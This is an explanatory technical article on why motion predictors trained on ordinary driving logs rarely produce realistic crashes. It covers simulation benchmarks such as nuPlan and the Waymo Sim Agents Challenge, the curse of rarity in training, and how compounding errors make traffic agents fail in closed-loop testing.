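# Why motion predictors trained on ordinary driving rarely produce realistic crashes, and what this means for testing autonomous vehicles

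## How learned traffic models are used to test autonomous vehicles

Developers of autonomous vehicles cannot safely try every new version of their driving software on public roads, so they do much of the testing in simulation. The software under test drives one car, the tested vehicle, through a computer model of a street, and other programs control the other road users. Most simulators in this line of research do not simulate cameras or laser scanners. They represent each road user as a box with a position, heading and speed on a map. Each run therefore takes little computation and tests only the planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the tested vehicle's path and speed.

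Traffic agents are the simulated road users that an autonomous vehicle encounters in a test. Many now run on motion predictors, which are models that use a map and road users' recent movements to predict their probable future movements. Motion predictors learn from recordings of real traffic, which contain almost no crashes, but a safety test needs at least one road user to behave dangerously.

### One left turn, from recording to score

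A car making an unprotected left turn crosses oncoming traffic at a junction with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. The driver has to judge whether the gap in front of an approaching van is long enough.

The test starts from a log, a recording of a real left turn. According to *Motion*, the documentation for a public dataset from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a log stores the position, velocity, heading and size of each vehicle, pedestrian and cyclist ten times a second, along with the state of the traffic lights. A map adds lane centres, road boundaries, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs. The log also includes the car that made the recording, and the tested vehicle takes its place.

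The simulator places every road user where the log had them, then runs a loop. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop for nuPlan, a widely used public simulator and dataset. The planner receives the map and everyone's positions and returns an intended path, such as rolling to the middle of the junction, waiting, and then turning. A controller converts that path into a movement a real car could make. The traffic agents move too, so the van comes closer and a pedestrian steps onto the crosswalk. The planner then receives the new positions, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle advances the scene by a tenth of a second, so a 15-second nuPlan run has 150 cycles. One simulated continuation of a scene is called a rollout.

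In closed-loop simulation, each action changes the scene that every road user meets next. In the older and simpler open-loop method, the planner computes a path and the evaluator measures how far it is from the path the human driver took, but nothing in the scene changes. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which open-loop scores did not correlate with real driving performance.

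At the end the simulator computes a score. In nuPlan it has the form

$$\text{score}=\prod_i m_i\times\frac{\sum_j w_j s_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The multipliers $m_i$ cover serious failures: causing a collision, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and making no progress. Any of them can reduce the whole score to zero. The terms $s_j$ run from 0 to 1 and have weights $w_j$ of 5 for time to collision, 5 for progress along the route, 4 for keeping to the speed limit and 2 for comfort. Time to collision is the number of seconds until two road users would touch if both continued their current motion. If the tested vehicle completes the turn without a collision but cuts so close in front of the van that it gets 0 for time to collision, with full marks on everything else, its score is 11/16, or about 0.69.

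### Who drives the van

The result depends heavily on how the van behaves. The simplest method is log replay, in which the van repeats its recorded movement whatever the tested vehicle does. This works as long as the tested vehicle behaves like the human who made the recording. If it starts the turn a second earlier, the van drives into it. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, note that log replay therefore makes real drivers look far more aggressive than they are. For *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,636 scenes in which the tested vehicle departs from the log in a way that puts pressure on nearby traffic. Under log replay, 83.46% of these scenes ended in at least one collision with the tested vehicle. Because the scenes were chosen for such conflicts, the figure does not measure how often log replay fails in an average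 test.

The usual alternative is a rule. The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, sets a car's acceleration $a$ from its speed $v$ and the gap $s$ to the car ahead:

$$a=a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $a_{\max}$ is the car's maximum acceleration, $v_0$ is the speed the driver would choose on an empty road, and $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants, which grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing on the vehicle ahead. An IDM vehicle brakes when something is in the lane ahead. In nuPlan it also follows the centre of its lane and ignores cars in neighbouring lanes. Pedestrians and cyclists still replay their logged motion, because Karnchanachari and colleagues judged their behaviour too hard to model. Montali and colleagues find IDM agents too accommodating. A planner can learn to score well by pushing in front of them.

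Learned traffic agents are meant to yield some of the time, unlike simulated vehicles that always yield or never do. The choice of agent affects a planner's score. Hagedorn and colleagues ran 14 planners in nuPlan, first against IDM agents and then against a learned model called SMART. Nearly all the overall scores fell with SMART, although many planners did better in lane changes and turns because other cars now made room. They consider the SMART scores more accurate, partly because SMART ranked highly in a realism contest, so their conclusion depends a good deal on what that contest measures.

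### From predictor to traffic agent

Engineers first built motion predictors to run on the autonomous vehicle, where they help the planner anticipate what other people will do. For the van at the junction, a predictor takes in about one second of past movement and the nearby map. It might give a 70% chance that the van continues straight at its current speed, 20% that it slows, and 10% that it turns right, with a predicted path for each over the next eight seconds.

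A simulator can use a motion predictor to control traffic by executing its predictions and feeding the results back to it. Hagedorn and colleagues repeat this cycle every half second. The model encodes the current scene, including the last second of everyone's movement, and predicts one short movement for each vehicle. The simulator carries out those movements for half a second, and the model then encodes the new scene, with its own earlier outputs now part of the history. Hagedorn and colleagues always use the most probable movement so that repeated tests give the same result. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it discards any unlikely behaviour the model had learned.

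The models differ mainly in how they represent the many things a driver might do next.

**Regression with several candidate paths.** These models output a small set of complete paths with a probability for each. Shi, Jiang and colleagues, in *Motion Transformer with Global Intention Localization and Local Movement Refinement*, present a well-known example, MTR. They group the endpoints of recorded paths into 64 typical destinations, and the network refines one candidate path towards each. At every future moment the predicted position $o$ follows a mixture of bell curves,

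$$P(o)=\sum_{k=1}^{64}p_k\,\mathcal N(o;\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of candidate $k$, $\mu_k$ its predicted position and $\Sigma_k$ the spread around it. Training raises the probability of the path the driver really took. For evaluation, Shi and colleagues thin the 64 candidates to six. MTR predicts one road user at a time, so nothing in its output prevents the van and the turning car from receiving paths that run through each other.

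**Next-token prediction.** Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *SMART*, borrow the method of large language models. They cut recorded driving into half-second pieces and cluster these into a fixed vocabulary of movements, or tokens; the version that Hagedorn and colleagues trained has 1,024. Given everyone's tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token for each road user. The simulator picks one apiece, and all of them advance together, so that the van's next half second can depend on what the turning car has just done. An eight-second rollout takes 16 such steps. Training minimises the cross-entropy

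$$L=-\sum_t \log p_\theta\left(a_{t+1}\mid a_{1:t},\text{map}\right)$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the movements $a$ in the log. Wu and colleagues also shift some of the training positions slightly off the recorded path, because small errors in a rollout add up and can end in collisions or cars off the road.

**Diffusion and flow matching.** A diffusion model starts with random noise in place of a path and removes the noise in small steps until plausible movement remains. *Language-Guided Traffic Simulation via Scene-Level Diffusion* (2023) applies these steps to all road users in a scene at once, which lets the model capture how they affect each other. *Versatile Behavior Diffusion for Generalized Traffic Agent Simulation* (2024) also plans for all road users jointly, using a mask to stop later moments from influencing earlier ones. Running the steps is slow,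 and closed-loop use requires running them many times. *Rolling Ahead Diffusion for Traffic Scene Simulation* (2025) describes an earlier model, CTG, that had to regenerate every agent's path twice a second. Flow matching, a closely related method, trains a network to learn the direction from noise to data and often needs fewer steps.

### The recordings

Three public datasets recur throughout this research.

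| Dataset | Driving time | Contents | Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 5.5 hours | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds | Boston, Singapore |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | 574 hours | 103,354 scenes of 20 seconds | six US cities |
| nuPlan | 1,282 hours | 73 types of driving situation | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore |

The Waymo, nuScenes and nuPlan datasets are not plain samples of daily traffic. Most driving is uneventful, as Waymo (2021) observed, and a predictor learns little from it. For the Waymo dataset, described in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) therefore searched a collection orders of magnitude larger than the dataset itself for merges, unprotected turns, hard accelerations and road users passing close to one another. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) picked the scenes in *nuScenes* by hand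 and included jaywalkers and other potentially dangerous situations. For nuPlan, Karnchanachari and colleagues told their drivers to drive naturally and safely, and left out night and heavy rain.

So the data contain more close interactions than an ordinary commute, but these interactions nearly always end safely. Papers in the field call such logs nominal data, meaning data from ordinary driving. The Waymo recordings also mix human driving with driving by Waymo's own software and do not label which is which, so a model trained on the recording car's movements learns partly from the software's driving.

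### What the realism contest measures

SMART did well in the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which Waymo has run since 2023. Entrants receive a map and one second of history, and must simulate the next eight seconds in 32 different ways for every road user present, up to 128.

Scoring is awkward because each history has only one recorded future, while a good model should produce many. The organisers' solution is to ask how probable the recorded future looks in the light of the 32 simulated ones. The 2023 rules do this for nine measurements:

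- speed, acceleration, turning speed and turning acceleration
- distance to the nearest road user, time to collision, and whether a collision occurs
- distance to the road edge, and whether the road user leaves the road

Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, goes through the arithmetic. For the van's speed, the evaluator pools the simulated speeds from all 32 rollouts and all time steps into a histogram, then looks up the speed in the log. If a quarter of the simulated values fall in the same bin as the logged one, the likelihood at that moment is 0.25. The evaluator takes the geometric mean over time,

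$$m=\exp\left(\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t)\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the logged value at step $t$. It then averages the nine results, with double weight on collisions and on leaving the road. Since the histogram pools all moments together, even a perfect copy of the log falls short of 1; Montali and colleagues put it at 0.722 under the 2023 rules. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the contest's official page, has since added a tenth measurement, for running red lights.

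The score measures how closely a model's rollouts resemble the logged driving, not how safely the model drives. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), SMART had the highest realism score of the models compared, 0.755, although it collided more often than models that had learned by driving among copies of themselves. The score is also a poor guide to whether a model crashes as often as people do. Almost every logged scene is free of collisions, so a model does best on the collision measurement when its rollouts contain none. A model that gave crashes their true, tiny probability would score practically the same as one that could never produce a crash. Several entrants in 2023 filtered collisions out of their rollouts, which Montali and colleagues compare to "trimming the tail of the distribution", meaning the removal of very improbable behaviour,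 including crashes.

Another limit of the contest for testing is that the entrant's model moves every vehicle, including the recording car. Waymo requires the part that moves the recording car and the part that moves everyone else to generate each step independently, given what has happened so far, so that a new planner could in principle replace the first part. But no outside planner is used during the contest. Zhang and colleagues point out that controlling every vehicle makes the task much easier, because a single model that moves both the van and the turning car can determine which goes first. A real planner is not coordinated with the model in this way, and may pull out when the model predicted that it would wait.

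### Estimating a rate and finding failures

Developers want two things from learned traffic models. One is an estimate of how often the vehicle would crash in real traffic. Montali and colleagues call this kind of safety validation one of the most promising uses of simulation today. Developers can make the estimate by Monte Carlo simulation, running many rollouts with traffic that behaves as real traffic does and dividing the number of crashes by the number of runs. The relative error is roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of crashes observed, so an estimate good to 10% needs about 100 crashes. If one left turn in a million ended in a crash, that would take about 100 million simulated turns. The traffic agents would also have to reproduce the probabilities of rare behavior accurately, since an error of a factor of ten in how often vans speed up at the wrong moment could make the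 estimated crash rate wrong by the same factor.

The other aim is to find situations in which the planner fails, however rare, so that engineers can repair it. One of the test sets that Hagedorn and colleagues use, Test14-hard, was made by running a strong rule-based planner on 100 candidate scenes of each of 14 types and keeping the 20 of each type on which it scored worst. Such a set exposes weaknesses, but it can't be used to estimate a crash rate because the scenes were chosen for their difficulty. A van that speeds up just as the tested vehicle commits to the turn belongs in the set even if that happens once in a hundred million turns, as long as a real driver might do it and a competent planner could handle it. Researchers who want more dangerous traffic in simulation disagree about which aim should come first, so they use different methods to produce crashes.

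## Why crashes are almost absent from what a predictor learns

Human drivers rarely crash, so a motion predictor that copied them perfectly would rarely crash either. Actual predictors lose much of the unlikely behaviour in the recordings during training and during decoding, the step that turns predicted probabilities into movements. They also receive no information about many causes of crashes, such as a driver's phone use or blocked view.

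### How many crashes to expect

Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, put the human crash rate at about one per million miles. At 25 mph a car covers about 0.056 miles in an eight-second rollout, so its chance of crashing in that time is

$$0.056\times10^{-6}\approx5.6\times10^{-8}$$

or about one in 18 million. If the left turn were no riskier than average driving, a developer with a perfect model of the van's driver could simulate it a thousand times a day for 49 years before expecting the van to crash once.

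A set of 100,000 twenty-second recordings, about the size of the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, contains 556 hours of driving. At 25 mph, the recording car would cover about 13,900 miles in that time. At the same crash rate, it would have 0.014 crashes, or about one in every 72 such datasets. The recordings also capture other road users. Ettinger and colleagues count 7.64 million tracks, each following one road user for an average of 7.04 seconds, which makes about 14,900 hours in total. Many of these tracks belong to pedestrians or parked cars, but even if they all belonged to cars travelling at 25 mph, those cars would cover about 374,000 miles and have 0.37 crashes.

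One crash per million miles is a low estimate, though, and how low depends on which crashes are counted. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.29 trillion vehicle miles in its *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), or 1.9 per million miles. Many crashes involve two or more vehicles, so the risk to any one vehicle is higher. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2023* lists about 9.6 million cars, trucks and motorcycles in police-reported crashes, or 2.9 per million miles. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis*, warn against confusing the rate of crashes with the rate of vehicles in crashes.

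Police records also miss many crashes. Scanlon and colleagues cite one estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of non-fatal injury crashes go unreported, and another that 84% of property-damage crashes do. Correcting for this raises the rate per vehicle to between 6.5 and 14 crashes per million miles. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco with supervised and driverless autonomous vehicles there, and reports rates from 14.1 to 63.9 crashes per million miles across these groups.

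| Crashes counted | Per million miles | Eight-second rollouts per crash | Expected for the recording car | Expected for all tracks, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figure | 1 | 18 million | 0.014 | 0.37 |
| Police-reported | 2.9 | 6.1 million | 0.04 | 1.1 |
| Corrected for unreported crashes | 6.5–14 | 2.8–1.3 million | 0.09–0.20 | 2.4–5.3 |

The last two columns assume the mileage worked out above, and a collision between two cars counts once for each car. City streets are also more dangerous than the average American road. Waymo's *Safety Impact* gives a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for the areas its robotaxis serve, which is higher than the national rate for police-reported crashes of every kind. So the round figure could easily be too low by a factor of ten or more for the driving in these datasets. But the crashes the broader counts add are mostly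 slight. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports for its own cars, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. A predictor would learn very little about a van hitting a turning car from a handful of such bumps among 7.64 million tracks.

The recordings may also understate dangerous driving because of how they were processed. For *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?*, Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) filmed robotaxis in and around Phoenix from a helicopter and compared their movements with the Waymo recordings. In all three situations they studied, setting off from traffic lights, following other cars and changing lanes, the Phoenix behaviour fell outside the range in the Waymo dataset, which had too few short gaps and abrupt decelerations. One explanation they offer is that Waymo's labelling software smooths the tracks using frames from before and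 after each moment, which can make a sudden stop for a hazard look more gradual. The comparison can't isolate this effect, because the Phoenix footage dates from 2023, while the Waymo recordings were made before 2021, in several cities and with older driving software.

### What rarity does to training

A predictor could in principle learn even a tiny crash probability correctly. Cross-entropy, the loss that SMART minimises, is lowest on average when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. The trouble is how little a mistake about a rare event costs. Suppose the true probability of a crash in the next eight seconds is $p=5.6\times10^{-8}$ and the model makes it a thousand times too small. The average loss rises by about

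$$p\ln 1000-\left(p-\frac{p}{1000}\right)\approx5.9\,p\approx3.3\times10^{-7}$$

If the model gives the van a 19% chance of slowing down when the true chance is 20%, that error adds about $3.2\times10^{-4}$ to the expected loss, nearly a thousand times as much as the error about crashes. A network with limited size and training time lowers its loss far more by correcting small errors about ordinary driving than by getting crashes right.

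Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, turn the problem of rare events into a theorem about training. Training adjusts the parameters of a network along a gradient, the direction in which its objective improves fastest on average over all the data. In practice the computer estimates this average from a batch of $n$ examples $X_1,\dots,X_n$. Write $Y_i$ for the gradient from example $X_i$, and divide all possible examples into ordinary ones, $A$, and safety-critical ones, $B$. Liu and Feng compare two estimates of the true gradient $\mu$:

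$$\tilde\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\qquad\qquad\hat\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\,I_B(X_i)$$

The indicator $I_B$ is 1 for a safety-critical example and 0 for an ordinary one, and $I_A$ is the reverse. So $\hat\mu$ uses the same batch but sets the gradient of every ordinary example to zero. The rarity of the critical events is $r=-\log_{10}P(B)$.

The theorem has two conditions. One is that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average:

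$$E[Y\,I_A(X)]=0$$

Both estimates then have the correct mean $\mu$, and the variance of $\tilde\mu$ is at least as large as that of $\hat\mu$ for every parameter $k$. The other condition is that squared gradients are, on average, as large for critical examples as for all examples:

$$E[Y_k^2\,I_B(X)]=E[Y_k^2]\,P(B)$$

When both hold,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\tilde\mu_k)\ge10^{r}\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu_k)$$

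For a single example, the variance of $\hat\mu_k$ is $E[Y_k^2]P(B)-\mu_k^2$. This is at most $P(B)\left(E[Y_k^2]-\mu_k^2\right)$, which is $10^{-r}$ times the variance of $\tilde\mu_k$.

If one example in a million is critical, $r=6$. The ordinary estimate then has at least a million times the variance of the filtered one, and at least a thousand times the standard error. Variance is inversely proportional to batch size, so matching the filtered estimate's variance takes at least a million times as many examples. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study of how predictors improve with model size and data, used batches of 512 examples. Those batches would have to grow to at least 512 million, almost the entire training set of 541 million. For crashes in eight-second rollouts, at one crash per million miles, $r$ is about 7.3.

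Liu and Feng were considering a different task from ordinary motion prediction. They wanted to train traffic agents to endanger the tested vehicle, and uneventful driving provides almost no useful training signal for that. A predictor trained on all driving learns mostly from uneventful stretches, which show how cars follow a lane, stop at lights and give way. For most of its training, the average gradient from these ordinary examples is far from zero. When the full gradient reaches zero at the end, the contributions from ordinary and critical examples must cancel, so neither is zero except in the special case where both are. Discarding the ordinary examples would therefore give such a model the wrong gradient, however precise the estimate, so training only on safety-critical moments suits some tasks and not others.

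The condition on gradient size may also fail as training proceeds. Liu and Feng argue that it holds roughly at the start, when the parameters are random. Later, the model is likely to give a crash very low probability, and such examples tend to produce large gradients. If squared gradients are $c$ times as large for critical examples as for the average one, the same proof gives a factor of $10^r/c$, as long as $c\,P(B)$ is at most 1. With gradients ten times as large, $c=100$, and a factor of a million falls to ten thousand.

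Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly, and that variance still grows steeply with rarity if ordinary examples contribute much less to the gradient than critical ones do. The reverse is generally true for a predictor of everyday traffic, so the factor of a million doesn't apply, but the difficulty remains. With one critical example in a million, only about one batch of 512 in every 2,000 contains any, and that example's gradient is averaged with 511 others.

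An experiment supports this weaker claim. Yan and colleagues trained a network on traffic at a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. It reproduced normal driving accurately but made errors in dangerous situations, where it had little training data. It produced too many crashes there because of these errors, not because it had learned how people crash.

### What scoring and decoding discard

Many predictors produce a handful of candidate paths, and researchers often score only the best of them. Ettinger and colleagues define one widely used measure, the minimum average displacement error, for a single road user as

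$$\text{minADE}=\min_{k}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t-s_t^{k}\rVert$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded position at time $t$ and $s_t^k$ the position in candidate $k$. MTR trains in a similar spirit, correcting the path of the candidate whose typical destination lies nearest the recorded endpoint.

The predictor keeps only six candidate paths for the van, so including one that ends in a collision means leaving out another. If the collision path cut the error by 20 metres in the one case in 18 million where the van really crashes, it would reduce the average error by about a thousandth of a millimetre. A path that approaches slightly more slowly, and fits a tenth of all cases half a metre better, would reduce it by five centimetres. An optimiser that minimises average error will therefore keep the slower approach and drop the crash.

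Other common measures have the same effect. Ettinger and colleagues also report an overlap rate, which checks whether any road user in the model's most confident prediction runs into another. A lower rate is better. Baniodeh and colleagues use a probability-weighted error, $\sum_k p_k e_k$, where $e_k$ is the average distance between candidate $k$ and the recorded path. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so a model gets its best expected score by putting all the probability on the candidate with the smallest expected error. These scores are for comparing models, and Baniodeh and colleagues train with cross-entropy. But a developer who chooses a model by these scores has no reason to choose one with an accurate tail.

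If a token model's vocabulary has no close match for a violent swerve or an emergency stop, the nearest available movement replaces it in both training and simulation. This rounding matters more for crashes than for ordinary driving, because a few tens of centimetres can separate a collision from a near miss. But Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that rounding may also slow the build-up of small errors in a rollout, because it hides some precision from the model.

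Decoding can then remove any unlikely movements the model has learned. They remain possible if the simulator samples from all the tokens according to their probabilities, but if it samples only from the few most likely tokens, every other movement has a probability of zero. The simulator makes that cut 16 times in an eight-second SMART rollout. Hagedorn and colleagues used the extreme version of this rule, which keeps only the single most probable movement.

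Drawing many rollouts and summarising them has the same effect, though milder. To compute their open-loop scores, Baniodeh and colleagues draw 64 rollouts and group them into 12 representative paths. Even from a perfect model, 64 draws for the van would include a crash in only about one scene in 280,000, and that one rollout would probably be merged into a larger group. The predictions covered more of the recorded behaviour as they increased the number of draws, up to 1,024, but even 1,024 draws would include a crash in only about one scene in 18,000.

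When their model drives the tested vehicle, it draws 128 rollouts and follows the one closest on average to all the others, with an adjustment for progress along the route. This is a good way to drive a car, but using it to move the van would filter out the behaviour that a stress test needs.

### Causes of crashes that are missing from the inputs

The model of Baniodeh and colleagues receives five seconds of each road user's position, heading, velocity and size, along with road lines and the state of the traffic lights. These inputs don't include whether a driver is looking at the road, has been drinking, or has worn brakes. NHTSA reports that 30% of US road deaths in 2024 occurred in crashes involving a driver over its alcohol threshold of 0.08 grams per decilitre of blood, and 29% in crashes that police linked to speeding. The model's inputs include speed, but they reflect alcohol only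 through its effect on the car's path. Alcohol may not have caused every crash that involved a driver over the threshold, and fatal crashes are only 0.6% of the police-reported total, but the figures give some idea of how much the inputs leave out.

The tracks don't directly record whether a driver's view was blocked. They come from the recording car's sensors, so they show what was visible from that car, while a truck may have blocked the van driver's view. A model could infer some blocked views from the positions and sizes of the vehicles, but not those caused by a hedge or a wall, because the maps in the Waymo dataset include no buildings or plants.

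Without the cause, a predictor can only learn an average over drivers in different states. If $x$ is what the model receives, $a$ the driver's next action and $h$ the hidden state, such as attentive or distracted, the best it can do is

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_h P(h\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,h)$$

A model that averages over drivers can get the overall frequency of a failure right and still underestimate how often it lasts several steps. Suppose 1% of van drivers look away for two seconds and fail to brake during that time, while everyone else brakes at once. The true chance of two seconds without braking is 1%. A model that draws a new action every half second, with a 1% chance of not braking each time, produces four failures in a row with probability $0.01^4$, or one in 100 million. A better model would use the driver's history, because a driver who has just failed to brake is probably distracted and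 will probably fail again. But it has to learn this from recordings in which such failures hardly occur, and it can only use the pattern in simulation after an unlikely first failure. Some researchers instead build inattention directly into the traffic agent.

*Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) also points out that when drivers notice danger, some brake, some swerve and some freeze, depending on skill, reaction time and attention. Several mild problems can also combine, such as a slippery road, late braking and poor visibility, none of which need be extreme by itself. A model without road grip or visibility among its inputs cannot distinguish such a moment from a safe one with the same positions and speeds.

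### Whether more data would help

The dataset of Baniodeh and colleagues can be used to estimate how many crashes more data would contain. It covers 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by human safety drivers, nearly 800 times as many hours as the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. At one crash per million miles, the recording cars would have had about six crashes, and at the police-reported rate about 17, though professional safety drivers may well crash less often. Including the other road users in view raises the total to at most 146 million miles, assuming that about 26 are in view at any moment, as in the public dataset, and that all of them move as fast as the recording car. Over that distance there would be roughly 150 crashes at the lower rate and 430 at the higher one.

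A few hundred crashes could be enough to estimate the overall crash rate to within about 10%. But a traffic model must also represent how that rate changes with the road, the traffic and the behaviour of everyone nearby, and there are few crashes for each combination of these. Collecting more data doesn't make crashes a larger share of it. Because the loss is an average, crashes carry the same tiny weight in a dataset of any size unless the developer deliberately raises it.

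Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes and described the loss by

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training examples, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they fit to the results. The term $E$ stands for the unpredictability of the data, which remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. The measured loss fell steadily with more computation but began to level off. The cause might be that the models were nearing $E$. It might also be repeated passes over the same data, overlap between examples, or the limited inputs, and extra recordings would not cure the last of these. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar flattening on a much smaller scale, in a model trained to imitate recorded driving. Its results in closed loop, including collisions and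 leaving the road, approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes.

Larger models drove better in the Waymo study. As computation grew, there were fewer closed-loop scenes in which the tested vehicle caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. This is good evidence for scaling up a planner, but it is very little evidence about whether simulated vans crash as often as real ones, or in the same ways.

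More data should help most with behaviour that is uncommon but not as rare as a crash. For a given amount of computation, the best motion predictor had about a fiftieth as many parameters as the best language model, and so trained on more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that predictors need the additional examples to learn less common kinds of driving. These probably include hard braking and near misses. Li and colleagues want to use near misses because recorded crashes are so scarce. Even SHRP-2, a large American study that put recording equipment in volunteers' cars, captured only 1,000 to 2,000 crashes, most of them minor, over millions of miles.

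Driverless fleets now provide data on real crashes too. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 180 in total. The company's sensors presumably recorded the seconds before most of them. But crash data accumulates more slowly as the cars get safer, which Liu and Feng consider part of the curse of rarity. They also observe that people typically learn to drive in under a hundred hours, so they see better generalisation and reasoning as another way forward that would depend less on collecting more driving data.

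## How distribution shift makes traffic agents fail in closed loop

A motion predictor that has learned almost nothing about crashes can still cause many of them in closed loop, because its traffic agents meet scenes unlike the recorded ones, where its predictions are less reliable. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use distribution shift. It can happen because the agents' own small errors carry a scene away from the data, because the tested vehicle does something the recorded driver did not do, or because a developer makes the scene dangerous on purpose.

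### Small errors that accumulate

During training, a predictor usually works from recorded motion, but in a rollout it works from its own earlier predictions. Suppose it places a van ten centimetres too far left. Its next input contains a sideways movement that few recorded drivers made, so its next prediction is likely to be a little worse. After a few seconds the van may be in the path of a turning car, even though each step looked nearly right.

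Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on how bad this can get, which two of them had proved earlier. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the model chooses a wrong action in the situations the expert meets. The expert here is the recorded driver. Let $T$ be the number of steps, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. The expected total cost $J$ then satisfies

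$$J(\text{model})\le J(\text{expert})+\epsilon T^2$$

The model makes its first mistake at step $t$ with probability at most $\epsilon_t$, its error rate at that step on the expert's path. After that, it may be in situations it has never seen, where nothing limits its errors, so it can incur the maximum loss at every remaining step, for a total of at most $T$. Summing over every step where the first mistake could occur bounds the expected loss by $T\sum_t\epsilon_t=\epsilon T^2$.

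The limit is much lower if the model has an error rate of $\epsilon$ in the situations that it reaches itself:

$$J(\text{model})\le J(\text{expert})+u\,\epsilon T$$

Here $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ stays small however long the rollout is. Ross and colleagues get close to this limit with an algorithm called DAgger, which runs the model, asks the expert what to do in the situations the model reached, adds the answers to the data and retrains. Researchers can't ask the recorded van driver what they would have done ten centimetres further left, so to train a traffic model on the model's own rollouts they need a substitute for the expert's answers.

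With ten decisions a second, an eight-second rollout has $T=80$. If $\epsilon=0.001$, plain imitation can add up to $0.001\times80^2=6.4$ bad steps per rollout. With correction and $u=1$, the limit is 0.08, or one bad step in every 12 or 13 rollouts. If the model errs with probability 0.001 at each step and never recovers, plain imitation averages about 3.2 bad steps per rollout, half the 6.4 maximum. About 7.7% of rollouts then contain a mistake, which on average spoils half of the eight seconds.

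The cost does not always grow quadratically. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that it grows only in proportion to $T$ if the model minimises a logarithmic loss, as SMART does, uses the same parameters at every step and imitates a deterministic expert. The paper also shows that quadratic growth can be unavoidable if the expert acts randomly, unless mistakes are easy to recover from. Human drivers look random to a traffic model because drivers with the same positions and speeds do different things. But they can correct most small deviations within a second or two, so $T^2$ is probably too pessimistic for ordinary driving and more realistic when the gap to the next car is small.

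For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in some systems where disturbances die out by themselves. The proof assumes that the imitator is trained without knowledge of how the system responds to its actions. The developer of a traffic simulator knows how a simulated car responds to steering, but not how other drivers would respond to that car, so the result may not carry over fully. In the paper's simulations, a network trained on squared error drifted badly. A diffusion model did better, and improved further when it predicted and carried out four or eight actions at a time. Both did worse than taking no action, because the system would have settled by itself.

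Errors also accumulate in working traffic models. *Apollo World* (2026), which describes a simulator from the Chinese company Baidu, gives this as the reason for a second stage of training on the model's own rollouts. Zhang and colleagues, who built ReactSim-Bench, cite earlier experiments in Waymo's realism contest, where models scored higher if they revised their predictions less than once every two seconds. They attribute this to the errors that each revision feeds back into the model. Waymo therefore requires at least about one revision a second. Outside the contest, a model that rarely revises its predictions may respond too late to what the tested vehicle is doing.

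### A tested vehicle that departs from the log

In log replay, the other vehicles can't respond to the tested vehicle. *AETHER* (2026) presents a simulator that reconstructs real streets, and sorts collisions by whether the tested vehicle was at fault. Under log replay, the tested vehicle had 200 collisions with other vehicles that weren't its fault, and 98% of these were rear-end collisions. It had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before impact in only 6% of them, so sudden braking was rarely the cause. Reactive traffic lowered the rate of collisions that weren't the tested vehicle's fault for all four planners, by an average of 0.28 per run. The rate of collisions that were its fault rose by 0.04 per run, which could be chance.

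A learned traffic agent should brake when a car turns across its path, where a replayed agent would drive on, but it may not learn to do so from the recordings. In the log of a left turn, the turning car waited while the van drove through. From thousands of scenes like this, a model learns that vans keep their speed at junctions. The recordings contain far fewer scenes in which a car turns across a van's path, so the model has little data on how hard van drivers brake when that happens.

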